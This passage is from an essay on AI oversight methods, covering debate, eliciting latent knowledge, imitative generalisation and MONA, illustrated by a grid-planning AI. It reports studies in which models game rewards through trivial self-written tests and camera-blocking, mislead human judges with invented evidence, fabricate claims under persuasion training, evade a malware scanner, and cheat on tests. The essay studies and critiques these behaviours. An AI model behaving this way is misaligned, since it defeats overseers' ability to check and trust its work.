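The theorem about PSPACE is still correct, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim. For debaters with limited power, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly the claims for which a debater can write out the whole argument and a judge can check it with the help of random choices. They called this a possibly important quantitative limitation, and "quantitative" seems right because the limit depends on how much computing power the debaters have.

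The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had looked over several of these arguments and found them convincing enough to move on, but hadn't established the result in a way that should persuade others. She also thought that a failure to reproduce the result with people would prove little, because AI systems trained for debate might become much better at such arguments.

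### Rewarding a debater for well-placed doubt

In the original game, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change his job. Their method, which they first published in 2025, works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits the case for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks the subclaims are to be true.
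3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a human to judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she named the right direction. She also earns something if his new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier ones.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can beat her argument without finding the flaw by saying that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, but that one must be false and so the whole claim fails. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he will be off by about one point.

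Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this on average against any dishonest Alice, with computing power comparable to hers. The guarantee is practical only if Alice splits each claim into just a few subclaims, because their bound on Bob's effort grows more than eightfold with each subclaim she adds.

The difficulty is that Bob can cast the same doubt on a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest Bob can shave a little off each probability, and the small errors add up to a large error about the conclusion. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. (The first version of the paper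 defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. The 2026 version corrects this.)

Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence do better. Suppose Alice says a drug works because most of the 99 studies of it found that it does. If 66 studies support the drug, at least 17 of those would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one flawed study is enough, so ρ is 50.

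*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain a simpler method. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. With 66 studies in favour, if the conclusion were false, he would have at least a one in four chance of picking a flawed study. If each claim at every level rested on 99 others in this way, a debate five levels deep would give him at least one chance in 1,024 of ending on a false claim. That chance is small, but Alice and Bob could repeat the debate several thousand times, whereas checking everything would mean looking at about 9.5 billion claims. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

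Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it asks people for judgements without assuming anything about how they reach them. An argument's sensitivity therefore limits debates of this kind, whatever rules they use.

The result is good for safety but less good for usefulness, because the judge rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, even when both debaters know it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims, where one false step invalidates the whole argument, into machine-checked proofs and keep debate for claims that rest on evidence. This wouldn't help with the substation if closing it had thousands of small effects and the benefits only narrowly outweighed the drawbacks. The planner might be right, but its argument would still be unstable, like the one with 50 studies out of 99.

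To argue honestly, Alice also needs to know the right answer to every subclaim. If she has learned to prefer reasoning about energy to reasoning about forces, she may not know any argument for that preference that breaks down into subclaims she can answer.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that anyone who accepts the extended Church–Turing thesis must also accept that a step-by-step argument exists. The thesis holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. (Quantum computers are a likely exception, but today's AI systems don't run on them.) If human judgement and the AI's processing are both computations, then what the AI did can be rewritten as steps a person could judge, with at most a polynomial increase in length. The result can still be far too long for a person to check. If the rewriting squares the number of steps,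 a million steps become a trillion, and a person checking one a second would need about 31,700 years.

If this argument is right, knowledge learned from data has a checkable form, and the obstacle is its length. But the steps in that form, like the multiplications behind the grid plan, may not provide a reason for closing the substation.

### Whether explaining costs more than knowing

The difficulty of explanation is central to Christiano and colleagues' report on latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses but doesn't reveal. In their main example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner sees only what a camera shows. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake and the AI correctly predicts that the picture won't change, the AI must in some sense have taken the theft into account. Christiano and colleagues want to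 train a "reporter", an addition to the model that would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter wouldn't have to explain its answer, because an owner who hears "no" can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work.

Training the reporter on easy cases, where people know the answer, does not ensure that it stays honest in hard ones, because two different kinds of reporter would get all the easy cases right. A direct translator reports what the model itself represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when a person would be fooled, and nobody can label those cases correctly for training. If people sometimes make mistakes in the labels, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. A grid AI with a human simulator would report that closing the substation was safe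 whenever the engineers would have thought so themselves.

People could be fooled in fewer cases if they learned more. Christiano and colleagues consider using debate, or large teams of people and models that divide up a problem, to teach people whatever the AI knows. They see a way for the plan to fail even if these methods work as well as anyone could hope.

The model gets its knowledge from gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to fit the data better. People get theirs by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take far fewer resources than training a model that could also explain why a particular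 protein folds as it does. In the future they imagine, the best way to understand biology would be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about these networks except that they predicted well.

This claim is about how much computing power it takes to explain a protein's shape, and it doesn't imply that no explanation exists. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that needs only slightly more computing power than training the AI without safeguards. Suppose training a protein predictor costs $10 million. An explainer that cost $10.5 million would pass their test, and one that cost $500 million would fail, even if its explanations were perfect. They call it plausible that an explainer would need much more computing power, but they don't estimate how much.

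Cost alone is a weak reason for rejecting debate, particularly in their own example. The owner of the vault isn't competing with anyone, and would do better to pay several times as much for a system that keeps the diamond than to buy a cheap one that loses it. The grid operator is in a similar position, since nobody else is reorganising the same grid and a few more months of computing would cost little compared with ten years of construction.

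Christiano and colleagues' concern is more reasonable for AI developers, who do compete. They worry that if AIs that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them despite the risk. A rule that applied to every developer could reduce that incentive. But even an operator with no competitors couldn't spend 31,700 years checking an explanation.

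The report also warns that the model that predicts best might not use people's concepts at all. In an easy case, the AI represents what is at each point in space, and the reporter finds the diamond by checking which points lie inside the vault. In a hard case, nothing in the model corresponds to a diamond. A grid planner might likewise predict every meter reading without representing anything engineers would call a blackout.

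Christiano and colleagues think translation could be possible even so. They imagine that aliens hand over the code of a simulation that contains our world. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but with the code running in front of them, they might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might "click into place". Their report lacks a general way to tell that a match is right.

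Its writers hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, but the problem is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to draw out latent knowledge by training models under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that they will generalise to an ideal overseer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then compared techniques for helping an auditor guess the secret. This is a useful test of ways to uncover knowledge that a model conceals, but the secrets were facts that people could easily understand, so it doesn't test the case where people lack the concept.

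### Choosing instructions that people find plausible

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes describes a proposal of Christiano's for knowledge learned from data. Instead of training a network and then asking what it knows, the researchers would search for written instructions that let people make good predictions themselves. They choose the instructions z that make this total as large as possible:

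log prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The prior is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. Each term in the sum measures how likely people following the instructions z think the correct label yᵢ is for the training example xᵢ. People can't judge millions of possible instructions, so the researchers would train models to imitate human judgements.

Suppose the task is to identify dog breeds, and every husky in the training photographs happens to be standing on snow. Two sets of instructions fit these photographs equally well. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the second tells people to answer "husky" if the bottom of the picture is white. With invented numbers, and natural logarithms, the scores for 100 photographs might be:

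| Instructions | Prior | Log prior | Log likelihood, at 95% per photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| White at the bottom | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | −5.1 | −14.3 |

The wolf instructions are chosen because people know that breed depends on how a dog looks, not where it is standing. People then use these instructions to label new photographs, including huskies on grass, and the researchers train a model on those labels. The model never has to generalize from snow to grass on its own. An ordinary network trained only on the original photographs might have learned to detect snow, just as the network in the Dreyfus brothers' story learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

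But the human prior offers only limited protection. If the snow instructions fitted slightly better, giving the right label a probability of 97% rather than 95%, they would overtake the wolf instructions after about 220 photographs. The instructions might also be "copy the answer of this large neural network", which would fit the data extremely well and teach people nothing. Barnes told Filan that people's prior would have to count heavily against that option, and that it wasn't clear how to make sure a more informative one would be chosen.

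Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and she admits that its use of words may be a serious weakness. Explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples, and people who look for features they can describe may not be able to compete with "non-verbal, unconscious pattern-recognition". The chick-sexing experiment supports her, since the instruction sheet helped novices a lot but left them far short of what a hatchery needs. Diagrams can help with dogs because people have good eyesight, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions for folding a protein.

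Her alternative is for z to be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain unit responds to dog ears and the final unit responds to huskies. The researchers would adjust the network and the notes together to find a combination that predicts well and that people find plausible. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the pictures. Written instructions would have to take them through each picture pixel by pixel. With correctly labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could do the task fairly easily, even if the detectors themselves remained black boxes.

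False labels are the main danger, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the training photographs as a real husky detector. People could catch this by checking the detector's connections. The label would be implausible if the detector received no input from the detectors for ears, tail and coat. There is some evidence that people can learn from a network this way. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images showing what the units in several vision networks respond to, and Barnes reports that the team learned a lot about dog breeds from it. But she doesn't know what kind of notes would let a person use all the knowledge in a network.

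Both versions need examples with known answers. With thirty years of records, the engineers can score a set of instructions for forecasting tomorrow's demand on about 11,000 days. They have almost no examples of closing a substation as part of a ten-year plan, so they would choose between instructions mainly by what they already found plausible, and all of them would have kept the substation open.

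## What an approver can do with a plan that cannot be explained

Under premise 4, an approver can accept a plan on the basis of its explanation only if someone can state the knowledge behind the plan in checkable steps. Suppose the grid engineers have questioned the AI, rerun it with different inputs and examined its internal activity, and still nobody can say why the substation should close. They could refuse the closure, or approve it because the AI argues well for it. They could also stop asking why the plan is the best one and check only whether it would do serious harm.

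### Refusing what nobody can follow

Engineers can easily refuse one plan, but an AI trained on results will keep proposing others like it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on loan applications, builds the refusal into training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and training favours the action that leads to the largest total

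r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for this step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on, while γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA favours the action with the largest

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but training gives it no reason to learn one whose steps look pointless to the overseer.

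Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Methods such as debate try to widen the spotlight, while MONA removes the reward for using strategies outside it. If the engineers used MONA to train the planner on simulated grids, they would score the substation closure before the simulation reached the next winter. None of them would have closed the substation, so they would give the closure a low score, and the planner would learn not to close it, even if closing it would have worked.

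In one of their experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but nobody asked it whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. For instance, as Lindner told Filan, a test might give the program an empty list and expect zero, and the program would then return zero for everything. Some invented numbers show why:

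| First step | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the total scores and favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the first-step scores, 0.10 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests. Both methods used the same scores. Across ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA did worse on the tests they had written but better on tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

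Filan wasn't convinced that MONA alone explained the result. If the scoring model had rewarded only correctness, trivial tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, and MONA would not have discouraged the trivial ones. Lindner thought the scoring model also gave slightly higher scores to comprehensive tests, as a person would, but the researchers hadn't run the experiment without that preference. MONA therefore needs an overseer who prefers the honest step at least slightly. A vague sense that the other step looks odd can be enough, even if the overseer doesn't know what is wrong with it.

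The drawback is that brilliant steps can look odd too. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents won't learn excellent strategies that nobody understands, and say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to reach this way. They think this loss is probably acceptable for sufficiently superhuman systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, similarly says that agents might perform significantly better if they reasoned in ways that people can't read.

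Nobody knows how large the loss would be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each point onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better if the overseer recognises good moves that the expert wouldn't have thought of. Filan, who follows computer Go, said that many AI openings that first looked wrong to people make sense after ten more moves, in a game of about 200. An overseer who looked that far ahead would reject fewer good moves. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on the judgements of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. The experiment would be useful, although Go players can look ahead much more reliably than grid engineers can.

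If an overseer tries to keep the brilliant plans by approving whatever turns out well in a simulation, training the planner on those outcomes would reward any trick that works in the simulator, whether or not the engineers understand it. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this on the loan applications, using a fixed model's decision from each summary as the approval. The model that wrote the summaries again learned to convey nationality through their tone, which it had not done when the approval came from a rater who judged only the summary.

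*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the clearest follow-up. It uses a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the original results, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the ideal approval with a simple learned model of an overseer. The agent never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. It may just have had too little training, about 1,500 steps compared with roughly a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything would rarely manage to block the camera anyway. Evidence from an ideal overseer may not carry over to a real one, but this result doesn't show how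 much performance MONA would sacrifice in practice.

The engineers can still work out when to refuse. Suppose the closure would save $200 million if it is sound and cost $2 billion if it isn't. Approving it makes sense only if they are more than about 91% sure it is sound. It is hard to see how they could be that sure without an explanation, a certificate or a record of similar plans. If the possible loss were no larger than the possible gain, they would need to be only just over 50% sure, and refusing every unexplained plan would be much harder to defend.

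Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still notice cheating and correct it. That has since become harder. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes models moving from simple exploits to deliberate cheating. In one set of programming tasks in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. Rogero finds no remedy that holds up as models become more capable. These findings make MONA's drawbacks easier to justify than when it was proposed, though they aren't evidence that MONA would have prevented these cases.

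### Approving the most convincing case

MONA doesn't stop an agent from trying to make a single step look better than it is. It concentrates the agent's incentives on the overseer's opinion, since later results no longer count. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely.

When an overseer scores explanations, training favours whatever raises the score. Good reasons raise it, but so do confidence, flattering comparisons and silence about drawbacks. An agent can earn approval by finding good reasons where they exist, but if a plan rests on knowledge that nobody can put into checkable steps, the agent can raise its score only by being persuasive in other ways. The plans that need the most scrutiny would then come with explanations chosen mainly for their effect on the reader.

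In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on people. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. In one version, the reward came from a model of how human judges had rated answers together with their arguments. People then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Training raised their approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

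Suppose half of all plans are sound and engineers approve 80% of the sound ones. If they also approve 41% of the unsound ones, an approved plan has a 66% chance of being sound. If they approve 65% of the unsound ones, that chance falls to 55%, barely above the 50% chance for a plan nobody has reviewed.

Someone reading at an ordinary pace couldn't have finished one of those passages in the three minutes allowed. More time would probably have exposed many of the false arguments, because the right answer was in the passage. Grid engineers would have months, but no document they could read contains the right answer about the substation.

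A persuasive argument isn't necessarily dishonest. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved a juror towards conviction. Against a juror who began with a 10% belief in conviction, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments also moved the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from inventions. The juror was another AI model, so the figures may not apply to people.

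Another of their findings is more worrying for an overseer who hopes to question the AI about its explanation. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying a given invented claim as false. A planner trained to persuade might therefore confirm a reason it had made up because it failed to identify the reason as false.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by giving the models guidance on acceptable strategies, training them on honest examples and penalising dishonest ones. The penalties were practical because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could look for claims that weren't on it. The engineers could check claims about load readings and repair records in the same way. However, a planner can still mislead by choosing which true records to cite, and the checker can't confirm a judgement that the planner can't put into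 words.

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA suggests that raters should prefer several steps they can follow to one leap they can't, even if the leap is correct. This would reduce the reward for persuasive gaps. But it also amounts to refusing unexplained plans, so it brings back the drawbacks of refusal.

### Asking only about serious harm

The engineers might not need to know why the closure is the best option. Showing that a plan is the best means comparing it with every alternative, and a plan made of 40 yes-or-no decisions has about 1.1 trillion versions. It takes only a dozen arguments to show that the plan avoids a dozen kinds of serious harm, and each can be made without explaining most of what makes the plan good.

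Much of this is ordinary engineering, which doesn't require anyone to know why the planner chose this substation. Grid operators commonly require the network to keep working after the loss of any single component. If the grid has 2,000 components once the substation is gone, engineers have 2,000 single failures to simulate, plus 1,999,000 pairs for a stricter test. At one second each, a single computer would simulate the pairs in about 23 days.

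Answering the narrower question also takes less forecasting. The engineers would have to predict demand and much else to decide whether closing the substation is the best use of money, but they can avoid overloading the neighbouring lines by measuring demand each year and acting if it grows too fast. They could also switch the substation off in year three but keep its equipment until year six, in case they need to reopen it. This would use up some of the savings, but it would protect them against a mistake in the planner's reasoning even if no one found the mistake.

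MONA already depends on this kind of judgement. Lindner told Filan that developers should let an agent take the largest step in which it can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something nobody can undo. On a power grid, that could mean letting the planner choose repair schedules freely but stopping it before each demolition.

One objection is that judging whether a plan will do "no serious harm" may depend on the same inarticulate judgement as deciding that it is "the best plan". The engineers can check for overloaded lines because someone thought of that risk. But suppose the substation's crew are the only people who still know how to maintain an old type of switch used at forty other sites. If they leave when the substation closes, the grid could become less reliable in a way that no power-flow simulation would reveal. An experienced engineer might feel uneasy about losing the crew long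 before she could say why, and a list of harms written in advance would probably omit this risk.

Farquhar and colleagues have similar doubts about keeping an agent inside a "safe envelope", a set of limits within which it can do as it likes. They think this is sensible for a task like managing the work of a data centre, but hard in the wider world, where there are usually many ways to bring about the same result. The problem gets worse if the safety check becomes part of training. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending out malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If developers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A planner trained to pass the engineers' dozen checks might likewise learn to cause a kind of harm that none of them covers, so the engineers should keep at least some checks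 out of its training.

Nobody can write down every harm, as the objection says, but that doesn't support premise 4, which is about knowledge that the planner has and can't state. The engineers judge harm using their own tacit knowledge, which they can rely on without explaining it to anyone. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, they should rely on it most for the kinds of harm they have had regular feedback on.

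Waste can also be a serious harm. If the engineers show only that a $5 billion plan won't cause blackouts, they still don't know that it is worth $5 billion. They could compare it with their own best plan instead of a trillion alternatives, but even then they would need reasons to expect a benefit. The narrower question therefore works best for decisions that are cheap or easy to reverse. For a single closure with the equipment left in place, it may be almost all the engineers need to ask. For the whole ten-year reorganisation, they can use it to decide what to reject, but it doesn't give them enough reason to spend the money.

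### The charge of a double standard

People accept plenty of expertise that nobody has explained, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a machine. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thought doctors should judge a diagnostic AI by its accuracy in careful tests, and that insisting on an explanation could deny patients a better diagnosis.

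John Zerilli and colleagues argued in the same year that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold each other. No one can inspect the processes in a judge's brain that lead to a sentence. People ask the judge to give everyday reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues thought people should generally ask the same of an algorithm.

London is persuasive about drugs and diagnoses, where doctors can check thousands of cases against what happened to the patients. Approval can then rest on a past record, which a ten-year grid plan doesn't have. Medicine is also a weaker precedent for unexplained one-off decisions than for unexplained treatments. A surgeon who wanted to try a new operation because of a feeling would first have to justify it to colleagues.

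Zerilli and colleagues' argument also implies that the engineers should ask the planner for the same justification they would expect from a human consultant. If a consultant proposed closing a busy substation and could say only that it felt right, the operator would probably refuse. Refusing the AI on the same grounds applies one standard to both. The engineers would be applying a double standard if they rejected a sound justification from the AI because they couldn't see how it had reached its conclusion, but didn't require the consultant to show this.

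Even then, there are reasons to be stricter with the AI. A human engineer has learned much the same concepts as her reviewers, so they can make reasonable guesses about what her report leaves out, which is much harder with the planner. She also shares most of their aims, such as avoiding a blackout, and nobody has trained her on millions of examples to write reports that win approval.

Human mistakes may also be easier to notice than a model's, because reviewers learn what a tired or hurried colleague tends to get wrong and look there first. In a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, students had ten minutes to judge programs written by a model. After training, the model's programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for and passed the students' own tests more often, but they were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' judgements were wrong 31% of the time before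 the training and 46% afterwards. Their usual checks had become less useful because the model had learned to pass checks like theirs.

These replies can be overstated. Human experts can be confident and wrong too, as Kahneman was about officer candidates. Consultants can have aims of their own, such as selling the operator another project. The engineers can also rerun the planner with different inputs, which they can't do with a consultant.

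The case for a stricter standard therefore depends on facts about particular systems, some of which an operator could test. The operator could take plans written by its own engineers and by the AI, plant in each the kinds of faults its author tends to make, and ask reviewers to find them without telling them who wrote which plan. If the reviewers caught as many faults in the AI's plans as in the engineers', the argument from hidden errors would be much weaker for that AI.
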